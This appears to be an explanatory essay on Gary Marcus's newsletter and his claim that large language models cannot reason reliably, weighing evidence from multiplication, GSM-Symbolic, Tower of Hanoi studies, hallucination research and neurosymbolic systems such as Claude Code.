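# Gary Marcus's Substack and the claim that large language models cannot reason

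## The newsletter and Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Marcus has written a newsletter on Substack since May 2022. In it, he argues that LLMs do not reason reliably, that they will keep producing fluent falsehoods, and that making them larger will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human thought.

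Marcus's argument predates large language models. He took his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and his early work dealt with children who say "goed" and "breaked", forms that no adult teaches them. Marcus and Pinker took these errors as evidence that children learn a rule (add "-ed" to any verb) and apply it too widely, while they learn irregular verbs such as "went" more by memory and similarity. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with a fixed pattern, and found that the infants could tell that pattern from a new one even when every syllable was unfamiliar. He generalized from this work in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), arguing that minds need some machinery for rules and that the neural networks of the time lacked it.

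### The newsletter

Marcus's newsletter began as a reply to Nando de Freitas, an executive at DeepMind, Google's sister AI laboratory. In May 2022 DeepMind unveiled Gato, a single network that could handle images, text and games, and de Freitas declared on Twitter that "The Game is Over" and that the rest was a matter of scale. In his first post, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus answered that scaling (improving models by adding parameters, data and computing power) was one hypothesis among several, with a bad record on a particular kind of error. The image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but still had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Marcus wrote that networks had grown from millions of parameters to trillions, yet the faults that critics had described in 1988 remained.

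The newsletter was first called *The Road to AI We Can Trust* and probably became *Marcus on AI* between June and August 2023. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine that reprints some of the posts, credits Marcus's *Controlling AI*, from June 2023, to the old name and his *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, from that August, to the new one. The dating is uncertain because Philip Rubin's *AI Reading List*, a long dated catalogue of the posts, uses the old name until May 2024. But a reader's private list could easily be late to reflect a name change.

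The newsletter directory Reletter counted 524 issues of *Marcus on AI* by about June 2026, or roughly two and a half a week for four years, and put the paying subscribers in the thousands. The newsletter's front page lists over 123,000 total subscribers. Marcus also reaches people outside Substack through opinion pieces in the *New York Times* and *Fortune* and testimony to the US Senate. His subjects have shifted over time, and the technical case rests mostly on older posts. Of the twelve posts in the archive from mid-October to about November 10, 2026, most concern share prices, company accounts and hacking, and judging by their titles, none concerns how a model reasons.

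### Three claims

Readers tend to run three of his claims together, and different evidence bears on each.

Marcus makes the claim about reasoning most bluntly in his October 2024 post *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, a response to a study by six Apple researchers. Formal reasoning here means applying a rule because a problem has the right form, regardless of the names or numbers in it. The title makes an absolute claim, which a single piece of sound reasoning on an unfamiliar problem would refute. The post itself makes the weaker claim that standard neural networks cannot *reliably* extrapolate and reason formally, which could still be true despite hundreds of such examples. Marcus uses both versions, and a fair amount of the dispute over his work comes from critics answering one while he defends the other.

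Marcus claims that hallucinations (fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported) come from the way LLMs work, so no amount of better data will eliminate them. This claim is separate from the one about reasoning, because a model could draw every inference correctly and still make up a court case.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), a commentary for *Fortune*, Marcus puts the investment in scaling as a route to AGI at around half a trillion dollars and calls the bet a failure. He does not say that larger models never improve. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a December 2024 reply to a critic, he grants that progress was rapid up to 2022 and says that his point is about shrinking gains.

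All three claims are about what he calls pure LLMs, meaning language models working without outside programs such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a proof checker. The restriction matters because few people in 2026 use a model that way for serious work.

### Rules and examples

The argument for the first claim starts with school algebra. In a rule such as *f(x) = x*, the variable *x* can stand for any number, so someone who knows the rule can apply it to a number nobody has ever written down. Ordinary computer programs work this way too. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit variables and with rules that apply to any value.

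Training a neural network adjusts its parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. The resulting function fits those examples and usually fits cases close to them, but nothing in the procedure guarantees a fit further away. Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He makes the same point with a distinction from philosophy, between the meaning of the phrase "even number" and the list of all the even numbers. In his view, networks work from the list and never learn the meaning.

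His standard demonstration dates from 1998. He trained small networks on the identity function, where the correct output is the same as the input, using only even numbers in binary. The networks handled new even numbers well enough but failed systematically on odd ones, which a person would have copied easily. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training included no example of copying a 1 in the last place.

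The even numbers are also consistent with another rule, "copy every digit except the last, and end with 0", so the networks' answers fit their data. People generalize differently from the same examples, and Marcus concludes that generalizing as they do requires variables that are there from the start, or at least machinery that can acquire them. Those networks had one hidden layer, and whether the result carries over to models with billions of parameters is an empirical question.

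### Multiplication

In October 2023, someone on X told Marcus that transformers, the networks underlying LLMs, can multiply. The evidence offered was a paper, *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) wrote that the paper used exactly the right test, but that the results showed roughly the opposite of what its title claims.

His example is 47323 × 19223. The school method multiplies 47323 by each digit of 19223 in turn, shifts each result to its place, and adds:

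- 47323 × 3 = 141,969
- 47323 × 20 = 946,460
- 47323 × 200 = 9,464,600
- 47323 × 9,000 = 425,907,000
- 47323 × 10,000 = 473,230,000

The sum is 909,690,029. The same method works just as well for other numbers, including those with fifty digits.

The paper describes MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records broken down into steps. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 83.45% for a version with 500 million parameters and 5.43% for ChatGPT. Its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers got longer. Marcus pointed out that a pocket calculator scores 100% at every length and needs no training. He concluded that MathGLM generalises by similarity, does better near its training examples, and never learns the procedure itself.

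The first half of the evidence is stronger than the second. A system with a reliable multiplication rule would not get 15% of five-digit products wrong. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, far more than 50 million records could cover, so a model that gets 85% of them right is doing something much better than looking up neighbours. The decline with length does not by itself show that the model lacks the rule, because accuracy would also fall if the model followed the rule but sometimes slipped. Five-digit multiplication takes 25 single-digit products. If each came out right 99.36% of the time, and nothing else went wrong, the whole answer would be right about 85% of the time. At eight digits, with 64 products, the figure would be about 66%. People working by hand also make more errors as the numbers get longer.

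Later models make the example even less clear-cut. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, an LLM further trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Marcus reported that its accuracy also fell on large multiplications. A model that can run code avoids the problem by writing one line of Python, and the interpreter returns 909690029, as it would return the right product for any other pair. The failure therefore matters much less in practice, but this does not refute Marcus, who wrote in the same 2023 post that "some kind of hybrid may well work".

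Arithmetic has also stopped being a good guide to mathematical ability in general, since a system can evidently be worse than a pocket calculator at arithmetic but better than nearly every mathematician at proving theorems. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean, a programming language for checking proofs mechanically, verified it.

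### Why he thinks hallucination is built in

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, in November 2022 and took it down three days later, after reports that it would generate scientific and political misinformation. Marcus helped to publicise these reports in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022). Galactica falsely stated that Elon Musk had died in a car crash, even though an enormous amount of text on the internet implied that he was alive. Marcus attributes the error to the model's reliance on associations between words. Musk's name occurs constantly near the name of Tesla, his car company, and Tesla's name occurs near words about fatal crashes. The model can combine these associations into a plausible sentence, and it keeps no separate record for Musk, with an entry for whether he is alive, that could block the sentence.

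His fullest version of the account came in May 2025, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, after the actor Harry Shearer sent him an AI-generated biography. It wrongly said that Shearer was British (he was born in Los Angeles) and had appeared in *Jaws*, and it misnamed his character in *This Is Spinal Tap*. Marcus compares the process to filling in a form with blanks for a person's nationality, occupation and reputation. Words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", so the model fills in "British" as the nationality. A conventional database would return what was in its row for Shearer, or return nothing. Marcus was particularly scornful that the correct facts were on the first screen of Shearer's Wikipedia page.

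In a shorter explainer, Marcus extends this into an argument about design. Language models produce true and false statements by the same process, statistically reconstructing likely words. Even perfectly accurate training data would leave some errors, because the process that lets a model say something new also lets it say something false. He wants systems in which facts are "first-class citizens", stored and looked up as facts.

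Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a group that included OpenAI researchers, offer a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare a model to a student facing a hard exam. If the exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance. Training and evaluation that score models this way reward guessing, so the models learn to guess.

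Kalai and colleagues agree with Marcus on a lot, and neither side expects a model to know every actor's birthplace, but they disagree about how to reduce false statements. If Kalai and colleagues are right, different scoring would teach a model to hold back when it is unsure, and false statements would become much rarer without a database of facts anywhere in the system. Marcus says that LLMs "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". If so, a model would have no good signal for when to hold back. The disagreement therefore depends on how well a model's internal uncertainty tracks its actual errors, which researchers can measure. The strong form of Marcus's claim, that nothing within the design could fix the problem, holds only if that tracking is poor and stays poor, which the mechanism he describes does not establish.

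### What he does not claim

Marcus expects AGI eventually and does not claim that machines can never reason. His proposed remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation and would keep LLMs as one component.

Marcus thinks AI can be dangerous even when it is weak. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society", partly because they were unreliable. By his figures, Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 to own outright. Propagandists who want volume and confusion don't need accurate output. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That spring he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently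 Need to Work Together* that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer with whom he disagrees about nearly everything technical, were both "really, deeply worried about AI".

In May 2023 Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Senator John Kennedy asked for three suggestions for legislation, Marcus first proposed a safety review before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. He also suggested an international agency for AI, which Altman endorsed at the hearing. Marcus later wrote about the hearing and called for an approval process for any AI deployed at large scale, independent audits after release, labels on machine-generated content, and strong liability laws. By then he mainly feared that the large companies would write the rules themselves.

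Marcus (2026) was no less critical in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* He listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that October, and wrote that one could easily argue the technology had been a net loss to society. He conceded that it had affected employment less than some people expected, and that friends of his got a lot out of it for coding.

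### The exchange with Casey Newton

On December 5, 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his newsletter, Platformer. Newton divided AI's critics into a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and a camp that thinks it is real and dangerous, and he treated Marcus as the main source of the first camp's arguments. He argued that people who expect AI to collapse take false comfort in that belief and fail to prepare for systems that work. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by then. Newton said the critics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers raised the ceiling. He noted that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Marcus once used to expose earlier models' failures.

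Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that this was not his view. "I always say that AGI will come, just not soon", he wrote, and he had told Newton so by email before Newton's essay appeared. He argued that a system can be both overrated and dangerous, and that even a 5% chance he was wrong about diminishing returns would justify preparing immediately, partly because he wanted a global treaty and treaties tend to take a decade.

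Marcus is plainly right about his own opinions, since he had been calling these systems dangerous for two years. Newton half conceded the point in the original essay, where he wrote that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". The remaining charge is that readers who hear several times a week that the technology is failing may well stop preparing for it to succeed, whatever the author says about treaties. That seems plausible, but neither man offered evidence of what readers do.

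Marcus told Platformer that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models then fail on slight variations. Fixing an example is indeed different from fixing the class of errors it came from, but by the same standard, Marcus has to accept that a class of errors is fixed when models pass new tests of it. He admits that this has happened at least once, with Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to. Models solved them sooner than he had expected.

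## Whether the models' failures show that they cannot reason

The argument over examples that later models get right goes back to 2022, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a new model fails at something simple and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. In Alexander's account, a bigger model of the same kind manages the task a year or two later, and Marcus finds a harder one. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original, released by OpenAI in 2020, had failed, and it got four clearly right.

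Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He tested only one child, but his argument doesn't need a large sample. A five-year-old has all the parts of an adult brain and is worse at using them, so a mediocre score on these questions can't show that a model lacks some special faculty for understanding the world. Alexander suspected that human logic itself grows out of pattern-matching, given enough brainpower and schooling. He cited the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the peasant declined to talk about bears he had not seen.

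Alexander gave this theory about a 50% chance of being right, and he mostly objected to Marcus's confidence. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and GPT-3 made fewer mistakes. Alexander guessed that the human brain might have 100 trillion, though he called the guess irresponsible. He didn't see how anyone could look at those two models and rule out a third that got everything right.

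GPT-4 passed most of the tests Marcus had given earlier models. Early in 2025 he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of the US states, and it left several out. A subscriber paying $20 a month asked o1 for the same table and got all fifty states.

### Marcus's reply, and what would count against it

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he still saw "zero qualitative change". He and his collaborator Ernest Davis had sorted GPT-3's errors into categories, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought later models still made errors in every category. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. It answered nine months, after explaining step by step that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

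Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's test. Alexander retried only prompts that the old model had failed, so he could detect improvements but not new errors. When Davis ran the full set, he found fewer absurd answers but some new errors, and the overall gain was smaller than in Alexander's test.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander's *Open Thread 228* ends the exchange with both men's probabilities. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without any further paradigm shift, and Marcus gave 10%. For AGI without added symbol manipulation in particular, Alexander gave 66% and Marcus 20%.

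The bet illustrates a problem with Marcus's reply. Two experts given a day will find errors in any system that makes them, and they would certainly find them in the five-year-old. If the "underlying problem" means only that failures exist somewhere, then only a system that never failed could refute him. Marcus wrote that if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the world, "I can retire", but he didn't specify what score would show that they had.

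A more testable version of the reply is that a model succeeds because a problem resembles its training examples. If so, its accuracy should fall when someone changes details that don't affect the logic. If accuracy holds steady across new names, new numbers and irrelevant remarks, the reply is wrong for that class of problem. In 2024 a team at Apple ran almost exactly this test.

### Changing the names and numbers

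The test used GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It is so popular that its questions may have leaked into training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, all solved by the same steps, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

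They also made harder sets by adding clauses that change the calculation, and a set with clauses that look relevant but change nothing. In one problem from the second set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

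These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of doing genuine logical reasoning. Marcus called the failures "too broad and systematic" to dismiss as individual errors, and thought nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation.

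The effect of new names and numbers is much weaker evidence than the effect of irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point on the new versions, and o1-mini did slightly better. The smaller models lost several points, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way because of chance in which questions were picked. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, argues that Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple treated the score on the original questions as if it had no such margin. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that on those assumptions their results are not statistically significant, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

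Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 open models, using a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, and for five of those the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts they tried. They also found that the new versions of the questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had denied, and that the larger numbers explained the effect in half of the remaining cases.

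The models' trouble with larger numbers partly supports Marcus, who had already pointed it out in multiplication. But Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to test logic rather than arithmetic, so the larger numbers confound their test.

Długosz and colleagues did not address the irrelevant clauses, and GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. The objection is that some of the clauses may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Opus write 945 new ones. On the full set, the drop reappeared. They then had another model, GPT-5.5, remove every question whose added clause a reasonable person might use in the calculation, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead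 of 3-pointers". On the 117 questions that remained, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o also recovered on the filtered questions, so the questions explain more of the change than two years of progress do. This weakens the case for citing the 2024 figures as proof that models can't tell what matters. But a language model decided which clauses were plainly irrelevant, so the surviving questions are likely to be ones that language models find easy. The experimenters used a model from a different company to reduce this problem, and a second, more lenient auditor gave the same result, but both auditors were language models. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every mistake, since Oliver's small kiwis are still kiwis and o1-mini should have counted them. A fair test would have people filter the questions and would include people's scores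 on the same questions.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published a study of reasoning models, and it caused a much bigger dispute. Its best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs in order of size. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

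The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a short rule. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767. The rule is the same for any number of discs, so the puzzle can be used to distinguish knowing a procedure from carrying it out at length.

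In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on this puzzle and three others: swapping checkers along a line, ferrying rival agents and their clients across a river, and restacking blocks. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero.

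On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine discs. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty left of their budget of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

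In the most surprising experiment, the prompt included the algorithm, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The same thing happened with the checkers puzzle.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took these failures as confirmation of his 1998 argument that neural networks generalize poorly outside their training data. He wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice, and that Herbert Simon had solved it with AI in 1957. If a billion-dollar system couldn't, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed to him "truly remote".

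### The objections

Alex Lawsen (2025) quickly published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections, some stronger than others.

He was right about the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. They dropped these cases from their revised version, but pointed out that the models mostly fail from three pairs upwards anyway, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 trips. The error was embarrassing, but it doesn't explain the models' failures on the puzzles that can be solved.

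Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for eight discs takes 2,550 tokens, and even one for twelve would fit within 64,000. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before any real limit, and suggests that the models end their answers early. One did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move with eight discs typically comes around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain a short list of moves, but not an error so near the beginning.

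Lawsen also raised the possibility that small slips add up, as they might in long multiplication. The published figures allow a rough check. If Claude had solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and failed the rest only through random slips, it would have got each move right about 99.82% of the time. At eight discs it should then have succeeded in about 64% of attempts, but it almost never did. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A system running one general procedure with occasional slips wouldn't behave like this, so something about the larger puzzle changed what the model did. This is probably the best evidence for Marcus in the study.

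For the third and most interesting objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs. They got it right nearly every time in under 5,000 tokens, although he had the budget for only a few trials. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so the models may have recalled one rather than worked it out. Still, a correct program is the general rule, written with variables. Marcus argued from the identity function that networks never acquire the rule. Here the models could write the rule but failed to follow it through 255 moves, which is a different fault and easier to work around.

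Marcus himself raised the objection that many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that this is why we invented computers, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. That standard is reasonable for a system that runs a power grid, but it is much too strict as a test of whether something can reason, because most people would fail it. By the end of the post he had settled on a more modest claim that hardly any of his critics would dispute, that LLMs are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

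A week or so later Marcus collected the objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper – and why they fall short*. One was that the paper was old news, because everyone knew that these models generalise poorly. Marcus asked why, in that case, anyone thinks they are the royal road to AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) doesn't really disagree with Marcus about the puzzle. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a link post about Marcus's piece, he replied that he didn't care about the road to AGI. He cared whether the models were useful, and thought they already were, especially with tools. Marcus responded that he could still address claims of imminent AGI even if the models had some use.

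Shojaee and colleagues reran some tests for their revised version. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output didn't prevent the collapse, and made it happen slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. There is less evidence about current models. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told John Pavlus, for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that Apple's results came from a training quirk in obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gave no figures. He may well be right, given how much the models have improved since Claude 3.7, but rerunning the eight-disc puzzle would be easy and more convincing.

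### Three meanings of "cannot reason"

People who say that LLMs cannot reason may mean that the models never reach correct conclusions through a series of steps, that they do so unreliably, or that they reach them by the wrong process.

The claim that large language models never reason is false. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. The model could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist whose criticisms Marcus often cites, told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". The absolute claim in the title of Marcus's 2024 post can now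 be defended only with a definition of reasoning that excludes finding new proofs.

Marcus usually defends the claim that the models are unreliable at reasoning, and his main evidence for 2026 is a survey by researchers at Caltech and Stanford. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorts failures into those that involve a physical body or environment and those that don't, and divides the second group into informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, and formal reasoning, which relies on logic. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus summed up the result as "lots and lots of problems, everywhere they looked". He disclosed that Noah Goodman, who co-wrote the survey, had worked with him at his first startup.

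A taxonomy like this is good evidence that failures are widespread, but poor evidence of how often they occur, and a survey from February 2026 necessarily draws on tests of older models. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings may not carry over to the newest systems, especially findings from small open models. Models are unreliable, but people are too, so what matters is how often a model fails on a given kind of problem, which can change with each release. Marcus tends to write as though the existence of failures settled the matter, but it does so only if reasoning requires the reliability of a calculator.

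The claim about process is the hardest to test, and Quanta Magazine reports most of the recent evidence for it. Kambhampati's group replaced a reasoning model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace readable steps. A 2025 study of leading open models found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the written steps merely prompt this retrieval.

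These results are a good reason to distrust the written steps as a record of how a model got its answer. They are much weaker evidence about whether the computation behind the answer is reasoning. People also give poor accounts of how they reached a conclusion, but that doesn't show they reached it without thinking. The shortcuts Mitchell describes are better evidence that a model isn't reasoning, because a shortcut works on one puzzle and fails on the next. But such shortcuts make the model unreliable, which researchers can measure with ordinary tests.

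Alexander's old question is also still open. If human logic grows out of pattern-matching, finding pattern-matching inside a model doesn't settle whether it reasons. Kambhampati's account is hard to apply to the solution of an open problem, because "stitching together" known pieces into a valid new proof is a fair description of what many mathematicians do. Outsiders can't check Bubeck's alternative, that the model reasons "like a human would", because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem.

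Kambhampati thinks the models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming because a machine can check the answers, which gives training a clear signal without requiring the model to learn a general method. If he is right, progress should be slower in law, history or policy, where no such check exists, though researchers would also find progress hardest to measure in those fields.

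## Whether systems that combine models with conventional software prove him right

A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi and has a computer run it is no longer what Marcus calls a pure LLM. It is closer to neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and symbol manipulation that he has proposed for decades. Most serious AI products now let a model use outside software, and Marcus argues that this means the industry has adopted his programme without admitting it.

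### The Claude Code post

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A user describes a change to some software, and the model reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The conventional program around the model, called the harness, carries out these actions and returns the results to the model. After the harness's source code leaked, Marcus wrote in an April 2026 post, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, that the leak proved him right.

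His evidence was print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" with 486 branch points (places where a program chooses between paths) and conditions nested 12 deep. He called it largely one big IF-THEN conditional inside a deterministic loop, which he said pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognized. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling", he concluded. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He also drew the lesson for investors that adding symbolic AI in the right places can achieve much more than scaling alone.

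The figures show that Anthropic wrote a lot of conventional code, which nobody disputes, but not what that code contributes. A count of branch points measures how complex a program's control flow is, and web browsers have many branch points too. Marcus says the file does pattern matching that Anthropic would not trust to a model, but he gives no example of a pattern it matches. The file's name suggests a more routine purpose. In Anthropic's documentation, "print" is the option for running Claude Code on a single request without an interactive session, so much of the file probably handles input, output and interruptions. Marcus's own footnote calls the symbolic code "a mess", which doesn't mean it works badly but does make it an unlikely candidate for the biggest advance since the LLM.

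Changing the model and the harness one at a time would show how much each contributes. Marcus reports neither comparison, but tests on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, give a rough answer. In 2024 the Princeton researchers who built a harness called SWE-agent tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of these bugs. It fixed 11% with a plain command line and 18% with commands designed for viewing and editing files, so the harness does matter.

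The same group later released a harness of about 100 lines, with the command line as its only tool, and ran many models in it on a different set of 500 bugs. GPT-4o fixed about 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fixed about 74%. Changing the model more than tripled the score while the conventional code stayed essentially the same.

Some of that gain may be spurious, because the fixes are public and newer models may have seen them in training. The models may also have improved for reasons other than size, since laboratories train them partly by rewarding code that passes tests, and running a test is symbolic work. Even the minimal harness executes code, so the comparison doesn't show that a pure LLM is enough. But it counts heavily against Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is good, because if a model can do this well with 100 lines of harness, a 3,167-line conditional is unlikely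 to be the main reason.

### What the word covers

Marcus's list of neurosymbolic successes includes several Google DeepMind systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and AlphaProof for mathematics. He also lists Code Interpreter, the feature that lets ChatGPT run programs, because he counts any call to code as a use of symbolic AI. His critics object that this definition makes any model that runs a line of Python neurosymbolic. The field's own terminology is even looser. The broadest category in computer scientist Henry Kautz's well-known classification of neurosymbolic systems includes GPT-3, because it takes words as input and produces words as output, and words are symbols. Since the term can cover even GPT-3, which Marcus spent years criticizing, calling a system neurosymbolic can't settle who was right.

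The critics also say that a network using outside tools belongs to the neural-network tradition at least as much as to his. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed that people do long multiplication by writing the digits on paper and then repeatedly recognizing simple patterns in what they have written. On this account the symbols are on the page, and the brain only has to recognize patterns. A language model that passes 47323 × 19223 to a Python interpreter fits this description fairly well.

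Marcus can fairly answer that the interpreter still does the multiplying, and that people who thought in 2022 that only scaling remained weren't promising models that were better at using a calculator. But his argument in *The Algebraic Mind* was about what a mind must contain, and a code interpreter is outside the network.

Marcus called for hybrid systems before ChatGPT succeeded, so critics who say he invented the position afterward are wrong. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he described deep learning as one tool among many and urged researchers to combine it with symbolic systems. He made the same case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus.

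Marcus now requires less of a system before he counts it as a success for his side. In 2020 he set out four steps towards robust AI: a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge, reasoning over that knowledge, and internal models of the world. In his Claude Code post, he writes that the first has happened and that the other three will follow. He deserves credit for the first, but his claim that Anthropic went "exactly" where he had been pointing for 25 years is too strong. A loop that runs a model's commands and returns the output is very different from the database of facts he wanted as a cure for hallucination.

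### Three jobs for Lean

Mathematics is a cleaner test case because the proof checker Lean is a very pure form of symbol manipulation. Lean can check a finished proof, which lets people know whether to believe it but doesn't help a model find it. Two other uses do help a model find proofs. Lean can guide the search, with the model writing a step and trying another if Lean rejects it. It can also supply training data, if a laboratory generates many proofs and keeps those that pass.

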